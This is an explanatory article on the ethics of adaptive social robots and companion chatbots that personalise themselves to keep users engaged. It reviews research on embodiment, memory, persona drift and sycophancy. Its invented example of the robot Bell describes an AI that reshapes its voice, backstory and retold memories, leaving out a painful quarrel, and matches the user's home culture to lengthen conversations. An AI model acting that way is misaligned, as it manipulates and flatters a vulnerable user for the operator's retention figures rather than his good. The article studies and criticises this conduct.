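# The Ethics of Social Robots and Companion AI That Adapt to Keep Users Engaged

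## What adaptive social robots and companion AI are

A social robot is a physical robot that communicates with people through human-like or animal-like social behaviour. Companion AI is software, usually a chatbot, that acts as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. Some products of both kinds learn about each user and adapt their manner, memories and personality to suit. The operator, meaning the company or institution that runs the product and decides what it optimises for, often earns money only while the user keeps coming back. Most of the ethical debate arises from the combination of this adaptation and the operator's financial interest in continued use.

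Paro, a furry mechanical baby seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, is among the best-known social robots. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with older people who have dementia, to stimulate memory and ease loneliness and depression. Paro has no language, but it qualifies as a social robot under the definition that Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro adopt in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019), which requires only one of six abilities, such as expressing emotion or having a distinctive character. Paro is modelled on a seal because few people have ever handled one, and Baraka and colleagues note that people may accept a robot more easily when they do not know how the real animal behaves.

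ElliQ, which Intuition Robotics makes for older people, is a tabletop device with a screen and a lamp-like head that swivels and lights up. It starts conversations without waiting for a command. Replika and Character.AI have no physical body. Replika gives each user one lasting companion to name and dress. Character.AI offers a very large number of characters, many created by other users.

The number of people who use companions depends heavily on what one counts. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots of any kind in February 2026. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found in a May poll that 27% of adult internet users had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven social or personal purposes. Those purposes include amusing oneself, which 66% of this group had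 done. Within the same group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults from the same month, found that 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. The 8% figure is probably the better guide to how many Americans have a companion in any strong sense, though respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a companion app. Much companion use also happens on products that aren't marketed as companions. In the Elon University group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

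### Why people respond socially to machines

Hardly any of these users believe that a person is inside the device. In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to machines even without this belief, a theory known as "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises experiments in which people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender expectations to it and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history only living things, mostly people, gave praise or took turns in conversation, so people respond to those cues before they reflect. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism in the sense of a conscious belief that an object has human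 qualities, which takes effort to sustain.

The original evidence for the CASA theory is weaker than the theory's reputation suggests. In the 1994 politeness experiment, a desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions, and then praised its own teaching. Students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same machine rated it more favorably, 5.6 versus 4.5 on a ten-point index, but each condition had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with a rating of 5.7 in both conditions.

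Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. A computer that talked about its performance was strange in 1994 but is dull now, and on this view chatbots and robots will become dull too. She cites an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot for three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies that chatbots are still new and give far richer social cues than desktop computers did. The point about social cues seems stronger. The machine in the politeness experiment had no voice or face and never called itself "I", so its failure to draw politeness in 2022 is weak evidence about a companion with a name and a memory. Both sides also have a gap in their evidence, because the classic experiments used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules, whereas a companion changes in response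 to its user. If novelty sustains the social response, an operator has a commercial reason to keep changing the companion.

It is unsettled what goes on in the user's mind. Reeves and Nass described people who deny that the machine is social but treat it socially anyway. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) suggests nearly the reverse, that people may consciously treat fluent AI language as intentional while their brain responses register that it is artificial. Either way, people still respond socially to a companion they know is a machine. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describes how roboticists give their machines emotional expressions, personalities and even genders to draw on the human tendency to see minds in things, a practice that some ethicists call deception and others regard as useful.

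### What a body adds

Andriella and colleagues argue that a physical body amplifies these responses, and they lean on a review of 65 experiments. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, gathered studies from 2003 to 2017 that set a physical robot against a screen character or some other weaker form of presence. The results favoured the body outright in 63.1% of the experiments and leaned its way in another 15.4%. A further 15.4% showed no difference, and 6.1% went against the body. People's perceptions of the agent improved in 43 of the 57 experiments that measured them. Task performance improved in 37 of 52. (The review gives that second total as 57, but its own counts and its percentage fit 52.)

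In one of these experiments, a robot asked people to do odd things, such as throwing books in the bin, and more of them complied when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. In another, participants could choose between a robot and its virtual version. They chose the robot more often and found it less annoying, but their ratings of the two did not reflect this preference.

The headline figure warrants caution because it counts how often physical robots outperformed screen characters, not by how much. Twenty-four of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants, and most research in the field up to then involved short laboratory encounters. All 65 also predate chatbots that can hold an open conversation, so a screen character from 2010 was a much weaker alternative to a robot than Replika is today.

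The findings on trust are mixed. *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015) found that people spoke and smiled more at a robot than at a tablet and were more likely to follow its relaxation instructions. Andriella and colleagues also cite a comparison of a robot with a smart speaker in which trust ratings did not differ, but people were more willing to keep using the robot after it had made mistakes.

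The longest of the trust studies is the most informative for companions. Van Maris, Lehmann and colleagues (2017) had people work on a shared task with either a physical robot or a virtual agent, in ten sessions over six weeks. Trust rose over time, and a physical body made no difference to it. The fuller abstract of the study, *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust*, shows that trust grew no faster with the robot than with the virtual agent. It therefore does not support Andriella and colleagues, who take the rise as a hint that embodied machines may become persuasive over time. Repeated contact seems to have raised trust, and a chatbot can provide that just as well. The physical body did affect comfort, as people were less at ease with the robot at first and more at ease with it by the end.

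The evidence suggests that a robot's physical body affects what people do (comply, carry on, come back) more reliably than it affects how much trust they report. This is a reason for some care with home robots, since users may underreport how much the robot influences them.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

The ethical questions depend on how a product changes. Andriella and colleagues distinguish three terms, mainly by who starts the change and whether the system keeps a model of the individual.

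| Term | Who starts the change | Does the system keep a model of the individual? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | The user | No, only the settings the user chose | Picking a voice |
| Adaptation | The system | No, it reacts to the surroundings or to people in general | Turning to face whoever is speaking |
| Personalisation | The system | Yes, and it updates the model over time | Timing reminders to one person's daily routine |

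The model in the last row is the user model, a record that the system stores and updates of what it has inferred about one user. Andriella and colleagues treat personalisation as adaptation with a user model added. They regard the three terms as regions on a continuum, since a single conversation may involve all of them. When people call a companion "adaptive" in everyday talk, they usually mean that it personalises.

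Further down the table, the system has more control and the user has less. Someone who customises a companion knows what changed and can usually change it back, though this takes some effort and technical confidence. When a companion personalises itself, the user may not know that anything has changed. In the Elon University group, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Surveys can't count personalisation in this way, because users did not ask for it and may not have noticed it.

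Both processes can change what a user would regard as the companion itself. The artificial identity of a robot or chatbot is the set of features by which people recognise it: its name, voice, personality, memories, role and group membership. Giving it a new sense of humour changes that identity, while moving a reminder from nine o'clock to ten does not.

### Two meanings of engagement

Engagement is how much and how attentively a person uses a system, and the word covers two different things. One is attention during a session, which a teacher or therapist who uses a robot needs. A child who looks away from a reading robot learns little from it. Researchers measure this kind of engagement by where people look, how often they take a turn in the conversation and how long they stay on task.

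A subscription business needs retention, the share of users still using the product a given number of days after they started. If 1,000 people install an app and 200 are still using it 30 days after installing it, 30-day retention is 20%.

Attention during a session and retention over time can move in opposite directions. A speech-therapy robot may hold a child's full attention for 20 minutes a week but have poor retention because the therapy works and the child no longer needs it. A companion app can have excellent retention among people who half-listen to it while cooking. A developer's report that personalisation raised engagement therefore means little unless it specifies which measure rose. Evidence that a robot holds attention in a lesson does not show that anyone benefits from using a companion every day for a year.

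It also matters whose purposes the measure serves. The user talks with the system, and the operator can alter or end it. The buyer may be someone else, such as a parent who pays for a child's robot or a care home that pays for Paro, the robotic seal. An ordinary customer can both stop using a product and return it, but here those powers may belong to different people. A resident with dementia can ignore Paro, but the decision to return it belongs to a manager who does not live with it and may value a quiet ward for reasons that have little to do with any one resident. A parent who cancels a subscription ends a relationship that the child may have wanted to keep. Buyers can correct an operator's incentives when they watch closely and want what is good for the user, but they can also add their own interests to those of the user and the operator.

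### An invented example: Joseph and Bell

In this fictional example, Joseph is a 78-year-old widower whose daughter lives two hours away. She pays 40 dollars a month for his home robot, which is about the size of a table lamp and has a camera, a microphone and a voice. Its software favours whatever keeps Joseph talking and brings him back the next day.

In January the robot has a bright young voice, a stock of puns and a short backstory about a workshop and a love of jazz, which the operator's writers supplied. Joseph names it Bell and turns up the volume, which is customisation. Bell speaks even louder while the kettle boils, which is adaptation. The other changes that year, none of which Joseph asks for, are personalisation.

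By March the companion has stopped making puns. Joseph met them with silence but answered a dry remark about hospital parking, so it now makes dry remarks. By June its voice is lower and slower, with a slight accent from the coast where he grew up. In September its backstory changes to include a childhood beside a harbour. Joseph worked on ferries for 31 years, and his longest conversations with the companion are about boats.

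The stories Bell tells back to Joseph also change. Joseph once described a week at a lake with his late wife, Ruth, and a quarrel that spoiled two days of it. He tended to end the conversation whenever the quarrel came up again. By autumn, Bell leaves the quarrel out when it retells the story.

In December Joseph talks with Bell for about 70 minutes a day, up from 15 in January. He tells his daughter that Bell is the best company he has had since Ruth died, and she renews the subscription. He has stopped going to his Thursday card game. His knee has been bad since October, and neither he nor his daughter is sure whether the knee or the robot keeps him at home. The operator has a record of the minutes and the renewal but no information about the card game.

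## How a robot learns about a user and changes its identity to fit

Bell's dry jokes, slower voice and harbour childhood can all result from one loop that runs thousands of times a year. The system senses something about Joseph, updates its user model, changes its behaviour and records his reaction, which becomes the next input. Andriella and colleagues call the parts of this loop the input, modelling and output layers, and place it within a six-phase lifecycle: design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and end-of-life.

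### The loop and the lifecycle

In the design phase, developers decide what the robot may sense, which traits it may infer, which behaviours it may change and what it optimises for. Somebody decided that Bell's software should favour long conversations and users who return daily, and that decision led to most of what happened to Joseph's companion that year.

A robot draws on four kinds of data about a user. The first is facts that change slowly or never, such as the user's first language. The second is behaviour, from a smile after praise to a daily routine. The third is task measures, such as progress through a course. The fourth is explicit feedback, which includes direct instructions and is the only kind that users reliably know they are giving. Joseph's silences after Bell's puns counted as behaviour rather than explicit feedback, because he never said he disliked the puns.

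During modelling, the system uses these records to infer the person's preferences, such as a liking for dry remarks, and to build a profile of broader attributes, such as age or signs of personality. It also identifies habits, which are recurring patterns that allow prediction, such as Joseph talking most after supper. In the interaction phase, the system adapts its behaviour to what it has learned. A chatbot can change its wording and timing, while a robot can also change its gaze, posture and distance from the person.

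While it runs, the system evaluates itself by checking its predictions against what the user does. Researchers or designers can separately evaluate whether the personalisation did the user any good. When the operator retires the robot, they must decide what to do with the user model. Andriella and colleagues add that decisions about forgetting come up throughout, since a system that keeps everything may end up fitted to how the user used to be.

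A robot can learn about a user and adapt to them without sophisticated software. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (Yang, Vindolet and colleagues, 2023) describes Snackbot, an office robot from 2012 that delivered snacks and chose its small talk from its service records. It told people who had been out "I missed you during my snack deliveries" and gave the number of missed visits, expressing a feeling based on a record of their absences.

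### How an early mistake confirms itself

When a robot first arrives, its system has almost no data about the user. Engineers call this a cold start, and Andriella and colleagues warn that it pushes systems towards stereotypes about age, gender or culture. If the system's only information about Joseph is that he is 78, it might begin with short, simple sentences. He would probably answer in the same way, and the system would log his answers as evidence that this style suited him.

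A user model can also be wrong without relying on a stereotype. Suppose that in the first week Bell raises boats once and jazz once. The conversation about boats lasts 12 minutes, and the one about jazz lasts 4 because the phone rings. If the software always picks the topic with the longest average conversation, it will never raise jazz again as long as conversations about boats average more than 4 minutes. By autumn the user model will list the man as uninterested in music, with high confidence. The low estimate for jazz rests on one interrupted conversation, and only another conversation about jazz could correct it.

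The standard remedy is exploration, in which the system sometimes tries an option it currently rates low. If Bell chose between the two topics at random in one conversation out of ten, jazz would come up in about one conversation out of twenty. Some of the exploratory conversations will be shorter, so an operator who wants long conversations has a reason to keep exploration rare.

Andriella and colleagues argue that a system cannot catch this kind of error by checking itself. The biased model's measured accuracy rises, partly because the robot's behaviour has narrowed what the user does. They therefore want outside audits to check how wide a range of behaviour the user model still allows. The risk is greatest for companions that talk about anything over months or years. Long use makes the user model detailed and open conversation makes it broad, but the evidence on any one topic stays patchy.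 Andriella and colleagues also suggest that users may come to see the robot's treatment of them as a picture of who they are. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not an experimental finding.

### A month of personalisation at home

Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues ran such a loop in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7, as reported in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children* (2019). Each home had a small robot called Kiwi for an average of 41 days. Kiwi played a space explorer trying to get home, and sat beside a tablet with maths games. The software chose one of five difficulty levels for each of ten games, so it had 50 combinations of game and difficulty to learn about.

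The system used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that score highly. A game at level 4 earned 4 points if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and lost 4 points otherwise. This rule steered the software towards the hardest level the child could manage. A second learner chose how much help to give after a mistake, and it scored higher for giving less help, as long as the child made no more than five mistakes.

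The team dealt with the cold start by basing the first guesses about autistic children on data from 31 typically developing preschoolers, each of whom had met a robot tutor once. The difficulty level then needed more than 100 games, or roughly ten sessions, to begin to settle, and two children played too few games for that to happen. Children whose best level was low were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children sat through many games that were too hard before the software adjusted to their level. If so, the slow adjustment was hardest on the children whom the first guesses fitted worst.

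Scores on two maths subtests rose by about 7 points each, a medium-sized gain. The seven children with usable video were engaged for 65% of the time on average, with no decline over the month. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of personalisation. The study had no control group (common in autism research, because the children differ so much), and all the children were also in full-time education and therapy. Scores rose whether or not the software had managed to adapt to the child, which suggests that practice, schooling or familiarity with the test accounted for much of the gain. One author had co-founded the robot company Embodied, and another joined it after the study. The study does show that the approach is feasible, since the robot ran without an operator in ordinary homes for a month.

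### The novelty effect

Kiwi kept the same character throughout, and only the games and hints changed. Designers who want to change more usually point to the novelty effect, the extra interest people take in something because it is new. Baraka and colleagues note that this interest may wear off after the first few interactions, and it can fade even sooner. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people to get up and move during breaks, and by the second session fewer of them stood up at once or stayed active. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites an experiment in which interest in a task had dropped after the second session with a chatbot, compared with a human partner. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) reviews earlier work in which some children responded less to robot tutors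 over repeated sessions and others grew bored with robots at school.

Lost novelty may not be the only explanation. The study of sedentary behaviour suggests that participants had noticed by the second session that the robot did not react to what they did. It also suggests that people become less polite as they get to know someone. If people lose interest because a robot does not respond to them, a more responsive robot should help, but if the robot no longer surprises them, the designer needs to add new material.

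Giving a robot a useful job is another possible remedy for fading novelty. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) followed families with a robot at home and found that use generally fell as the novelty faded. Jokes and dances dropped off quickly, while the core activities held up better. This pattern is illustrated with one family, described as fairly representative, so it only suggests that a robot with a useful job needs less novelty. The remedy is harder to apply to a companion, because its job is conversation.

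Little is known about how quickly the effect fades with today's companions. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that few field studies follow the same people over repeated encounters, and that much of the research predates robots that use language models to converse.

### Memory as a reason to come back

Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, tested whether a relationship with a robot could keep children engaged after the novelty wore off. Forty-six Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10, had five conversations of about 15 minutes with a robot called Hero over two months. All heard the same running story, in which Hero trains for the Robot Olympics. With 24 of the children, the robot also used a stored history from the second session onward.

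The history fed eight changes to the conversation:

- The robot used the child's name.
- It mentioned personal facts, such as a favourite animal.
- It referred back to earlier topics.
- The child's choices in the story carried over between sessions.
- Some topics matched the child's interests.
- A secret handshake that the child had helped invent replaced a wave.
- The robot introduced topics by linking them to the child.
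- It announced what it would talk about next time.

Together these came to about one change a minute. The control group got generic versions of equal length.

After the fifth session, children in the memory group were more willing to continue than those in the control group, with a median of 4.8 out of 5 against 4.3, a large difference by the usual standards (d = 0.85). But the difference in how the two groups' interest changed over all five sessions fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07), and the researchers compared the final sessions only after seeing the scores diverge. The analysis also excluded two children in the control group who had dropped out by then. If they left because they were bored, the true gap was somewhat larger.

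The result for closeness is firmer. Children in both groups felt less close to the robot in the fifth session than in the third, but closeness fell less with memory, to 3.95, than without it, to 3.41. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children may first have rated the friendship they imagined and later the one they had.

The children did not disclose more about themselves to the robot with a memory, but 44% smiled at the secret handshake, compared with 14% at the ordinary wave. Part of that difference is probably unrelated to memory, because the handshake was a little dance routine, which is more fun than a wave. Only one coder rated the children's reactions.

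A later study by Ligthart (2024) returned to 113 children at six schools after nine months. The robot, now a maths tutor, began by summarising a few things it had stored about each child. This personalisation helped sustain the relationship, but only if the children noticed the references to the past. This gives designers a reason to have the robot mention what it remembers, rather than let its memories shape its behaviour unnoticed.

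Yang and colleagues reviewed ten studies of personalised robots, including Hero and Kiwi, and found many reported benefits but little research on harms. One exception was a study of a robot that learned to recognise objects from its users, in which people rated the personalised version as less safe.

### Which parts of an identity can change

Hero's character stayed fixed while its memories grew. Designers can also change every other part of an artificial identity, including a companion's accent, appearance, habits of speech and gesture, backstory, goals and the groups it appears to belong to.

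*Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, 2025) applies a theory from social psychology that separates personal identity, which distinguishes someone as an individual, from social identity, which comes from belonging to groups. In the theory's founding experiments, researchers sorted people into meaningless groups, such as "over-estimators" and "under-estimators", and the participants then gave more points to members of their own group. An artificial agent also has an individual identity, the features that distinguish it from other agents, and a social identity, such as an apparent nationality, gender, age or profession. The broadest category, above both of these, is human or machine.

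Seaborn argues that people currently decide a robot's identity for it, with designers supplying the cues and users interpreting them. In one experiment she describes, researchers gave a robot either a German or a Turkish name, and the name alone changed how favourably people saw it. In another, participants cooperated more with robots assigned to their own group, although every robot was the same model. However, matching a robot's identity to the user's does not always help. Swedish participants rated a robot with a Swedish accent as less competent than robots with other accents, and a study of matching genders found no effect.

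Bell's dry humour changed its individual identity, while its coastal accent and harbour childhood changed its social identity by making it seem to come from Joseph's own people. The software arrived at that group by keeping whatever went with longer conversations, without a designer picking it. Unlike a better joke, the accent may therefore draw on affection that Joseph formed for other people long before he owned a robot.

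### Companions built on language models

A language model has no access to earlier conversations unless software supplies them. It computes each reply from the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. To give a companion a lasting character, the developer fills that window with a persona prompt (written instructions about who the companion is), a selection of stored memories and the recent conversation.

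Each ingredient gives the operator a way to change the companion. Software can rewrite the persona prompt for one user, for example by replacing "loves puns" with "has a dry wit". It can also change which memories it retrieves. If it ranked the memory of the quarrel low, Bell's version of the week at the lake could omit the quarrel even though no one had deleted it. Further training changes the model itself and usually affects every companion that runs on it.

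Developers often leave much of the persona unspecified. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) examined ten recent studies of robots that use language models. Nine in ten of the prompts defined an identity and six in ten stated a task, but only three in ten described how to adapt to the user. None stated the limits of the robot's body or abilities, so a model may speak as a robot without being told what that robot can see or do. The researchers propose that every prompt cover eight components: identity, capability limits, transparency, task, handling of failure, privacy, adaptation to the user and ethical red lines. They also gathered 27 experts in three discussion groups, who saw keeping an identity stable over time mainly as a memory problem. One group doubted that prompts could do this for long, because the context window is limited.

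A companion's personality can also shift when nobody has changed anything, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one explanation, which is that the persona prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. A 300-word prompt makes up three quarters of the text after 100 words of conversation but less than 3% after 10,000. A prompt's share of the text is only a rough measure of its influence, but that influence does seem to weaken. The paper also suggests that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and please the user, may make the problem worse.

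An often-cited early experiment found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) explains that the experiment had LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, talk to itself. Newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations on long coding sessions and found drift across model families, though the amount varied widely. Compressing the earlier conversation into a summary did not reliably reset the drift. The models continued transcripts they had not produced, so how far each would drift in its own session remains untested.

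The subject of a conversation also affects how far a model moves from its default persona, the helpful assistant that its developers trained. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this movement in a model's internal activity, using 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each type of topic, with another model playing the user. The model stayed close to its default in conversations about coding and writing. It moved well away in emotional conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, although the simulated user was not trying to cause this.

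The finding is worrying because emotional conversation is a large part of what companions are for, but it applies to them only indirectly. The experiment measured departures from the assistant persona, and a companion has already been prompted to depart from it. A companion might drift further from that persona or back towards it. It might also drift towards the user, whose words make up a growing share of the context. Joseph could not distinguish drift towards the user from personalisation, and the operator might struggle to as well.

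### Staying recognisable while adapting

If a companion's identity can change by design or by accident, its designers need some idea of what should stay the same. In *Designing Artificial Identity*, Bransky, Sweetser and colleagues (2026) offer twelve principles on three levels, each with questions for designers.

| Level | Principles | A question for Bell's designers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Recognisability, consistent behaviour, identity continuity, memory, persistent goals | Which traits should be the same in December as in January? |
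| Group | Membership signalling, social alignment, role clarity | Which community does the accent suggest, and is Bell a friend or an aide? |
| Societal | Benevolence, artificiality, social justice, transparency | Does the harbour childhood mislead Joseph, and can he find out why it appeared? |

Bransky and colleagues ask for consistent behaviour in the form of "coherence under bounded adaptation", meaning that an agent will change but its changes must stay within limits. They do not define those limits in their framework. They call their principles preliminary and have not yet formally evaluated them in design work. They developed the principles mainly for agents that move between bodies, for example from a robot to a phone, and say it is still an open question how well they fit long-term companions.

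The evidence on recognition comes from the same setting. One study that Bransky and colleagues cite found that personality was the strongest cue by which people recognised an agent in a new body, ahead of appearance. In another, many people failed to recognise a robotic pet after it moved, although its behaviour had stayed consistent. Those changes were sudden, whereas Bell changed gradually and kept its name and lamp-sized body, so Joseph would have recognised it every day of the year. Recognisability is therefore too weak a test for a companion that adapts slowly. A monthly limit on change would not help much either, because each of Bell's changes was modest, so the limit has to apply to the total change since Joseph first met it.

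A robot can respect such a limit by varying its content while keeping its character fixed. The interviews in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) give some support for this approach. One participant understood the exercises better as the sessions became familiar. Another found that the robot had become predictable, and so felt better prepared but reflected less. The paper recommends a pattern that users can follow, with variations to keep them engaged. Hero worked in much the same way, with a fixed character and story but topics that followed each child's interests.

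The obvious drawback of a fixed character is that Bell would still be making puns. The operator could let Joseph decide by having Bell ask whether he would like fewer of them, which would make the change customisation rather than personalisation. Bransky and colleagues cite work in which users appreciated stable personalities and often wanted to set the traits themselves. However, Yang and colleagues describe an exercise study in which people placed more trust in a robot that chose their exercises than in one that let them choose. But choosing someone's next exercise is a much smaller matter than choosing their companion's personality, and Joseph could answer a question about puns in a few seconds.

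## Arguments for and against shaping a companion to its user

Suppose a charity ran Joseph's robot, charged nothing for it and gained nothing from long conversations. Its staff might still want Bell to drop the puns and take up the harbour childhood, because they thought a companion with more in common with Joseph would do him more good. Philosophers and robot designers disagree about whether the staff would be right, and the answer does not depend on anyone's profits.

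### Why a good fit might help the user

Many designers conclude, for practical reasons, that a robot has to suit its user to do its job for long, because a robot left in a cupboard cannot remind anyone to take a pill.

Abdollahi, Mollahosseini and colleagues (2017) worked from this assumption in *A Pilot Study on Using an Intelligent Life-like Robot as a Companion*. They put a talking robot called Ryan in the rooms of six older people at a senior living facility in Denver, most of them for four to six weeks. The study was aimed at people with dementia or depression. Each robot held its user's photographs, favourite music and daily schedule. The users also chose their robots' names, and one man named his after his late wife.

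The six spent an average of two hours and ten minutes a day with Ryan, and they did not talk with it less as the four weeks went on. They rated the album of their own photos above every other feature, at 4.3 out of 5. Five of the six asked to keep the robot for longer, but in the exit survey, agreement with wanting it at home again averaged only 3.3. Nobody used a version of Ryan without the personal material, so the pilot can't show that this material held people's interest. Two of the four researchers also worked for Ryan's maker.

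A second argument for shaping a companion to its user is that people like being known. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from the 1990s in which users preferred computers that matched their personality and grew more like them over time. But the same research found that users preferred computers that flattered them, so liking a companion is weak evidence that it does the user any good.

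The more interesting argument compares companions to friends. Nyholm notes that psychologists treat mimicry as a sign of rapport between people, and that some researchers want robots to mimic too. Friends pick up each other's jokes and learn which subjects to avoid. Someone who stops making puns around a brother-in-law who hates them has done what Bell did, and it seems odd to object when a companion shows the same consideration.

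A good reply to the argument from use is that it justifies very little, only the changes that the benefit depends on. Ryan could not give useful reminders without knowing a person's schedule, but it could have given them in any accent. Children's engagement with Kiwi, the home maths robot, held up for a month although its character never changed. In a friendship, someone who stops making puns for a friend gives up something he enjoyed and can expect the friend to put up with something in return, whereas Bell gives up nothing.

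### Whether a robot can be a friend

How much that difference matters depends on what friendship requires. Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility, pleasure and virtue, and regarded only the last as complete. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher set out the critics' argument that robots cannot be virtue friends. The critics say that virtue friendship requires mutuality (shared values, interests and concerns), authenticity in how each friend presents himself, equality and diversity, and that robots cannot meet these conditions. Danaher gives the example of a tennis partner who lies about his job and family. The tennis would be just as enjoyable, but the lies would matter in a virtue friend.

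Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, rejects the critics' conclusion. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, he argues that people cannot look inside a friend's mind, so they judge a friend's sincerity and concern by "certain consistent performances". If those performances are enough between humans, he argues, it would be arbitrary to reject the same performances from a robot.

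Maartje de Graaf's 2016 evaluation of human-robot relationships also belongs with the arguments that a robot that convincingly behaves like a friend may count as one. Nyholm reports that de Graaf thinks a robot's physical presence, speech, gestures and facial expressions encourage people to treat it as human. This explains why people respond as they do but leaves open whether they are right to do so.

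Danaher's argument is weakest where it moves from evidence to friendship. People judge whether a friend cares by the friend's behaviour, but they can also use other evidence. Someone who learns that a friend was paid by the hour will reconsider the friendship, even though the friend behaved consistently. Bell's operator has similar evidence, because the operator knows that the software kept whatever was associated with longer conversations.

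Danaher's argument also fits badly with companions that adapt to their users, because it relies on consistent performances. In September, for example, Bell began claiming to have had a childhood. A person who invented a childhood would lose friends when those friends found out. The best-known defence of robot friendship therefore supports a companion with a stable character better than one that reshapes itself.

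Danaher's more modest fallback position is that robots can fill lesser friendship roles and complement friendships between people. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* takes a similar view, treating friendship as a matter of degree and arguing that people could already have some degree of it with robots. This limited claim seems right. Few people expect Aristotle's virtue friendship from their tennis partners, and a man who enjoys talking about boats with a robot has gained something even if it falls well short of that ideal.

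How the user understands the relationship matters too. In a doctoral thesis on what she calls quasi-friendships with robots, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes users who believe a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from users who only imagine it as part of a game. A user who is playing can enjoy a tailored backstory much as he would a novel, but one who believes in the friendship may take the harbour childhood as a sign that he and Bell share a past.

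### A companion with no standpoint of its own

Sherry Turkle doubts that such relationships are harmless, even when users enjoy them. In Nyholm's summary of her 2011 account of what she calls the "robotic moment", she argues that replacing human relationships with robotic ones leads to isolation because the robotic ones are an illusion. In later work, she fears that people will get out of practice at valued parts of being human.

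Kirk and colleagues warn that relationships without friction could leave people less able to compromise, handle conflict and accept that others are different from them. Some developers treat the lack of friction as an attraction. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and "never criticises you".

A friend can disagree with you because he has views he did not get from you. He can also expect things of you, such as a hospital visit or a returned call. Joseph's reactions determine which opinions Bell keeps, and nothing bad happens to the robot if he ignores it for a week. Danaher himself shares part of this concern. According to Nyholm, Danaher argues that people who form relationships with robots may go out into the world less and exercise their moral agency less, until they mainly receive benefits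 from machines.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that people expect to affect each other and to be similarly vulnerable, while a social robot influences its user without the social features that would let the user influence it in return. This can't be quite right for a companion that personalises, since Bell changed more for Joseph in one year than most friends would in ten. But Bell has nothing to lose, so its changes only seem to show regard for him.

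Defenders can reply that a companion need not give way on everything. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidance that Intuition Robotics wrote for its robot ElliQ. The company gives ElliQ a fixed character, with things it will never say or do even if the user asks. ElliQ can propose a goal, such as more exercise, which the user may decline. Two of the paper's seven authors are the company's chief executive and product lead. The paper analyses documents rather than conversations, so it is evidence of what the company intends, not of how ElliQ behaves in people's homes.

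Berlinger and colleagues also point out that people have long called dogs their companions, so a companion need not be human. But the example partly supports the case against shaping a companion to its user. A dog needs walks even when it rains and resists baths, and many owners would say that looking after a dog is part of what they value about having one.

Making the software disagree more often would not answer the objection if it learned when to disagree from the user's reactions, because it would soon disagree only as much as the user enjoyed. Its disagreement has to be based on something outside the relationship, such as medical fact or a limit that the designers set beforehand. The objection therefore applies most seriously to companions whose whole character can change. It hardly applies to a maths tutor, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the child would like to hear.

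### Matching the user's group

Bell's coastal accent raises the separate problem of using group loyalty. Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?*, tested the effect of this kind of matching. Their robot, Sam, asked unsuspecting passers-by for help, using a little information about each person's background to choose its story and wording. Sanoubari (2018), in *A Machiavellian robot in the wild*, describes comparing a robot that matched the person's culture with one that mismatched it. People helped significantly longer when the culture matched.

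Berzuk and colleagues, whose team includes James Young, one of Sam's developers, found that people helped a culturally matched robot for nearly 30% longer than a mismatched one. Switching between fixed scripts was enough to produce this difference. However, a script from the wrong culture may put people off, which could explain part of the difference. A comparison with a neutral script would show how much a good match adds.

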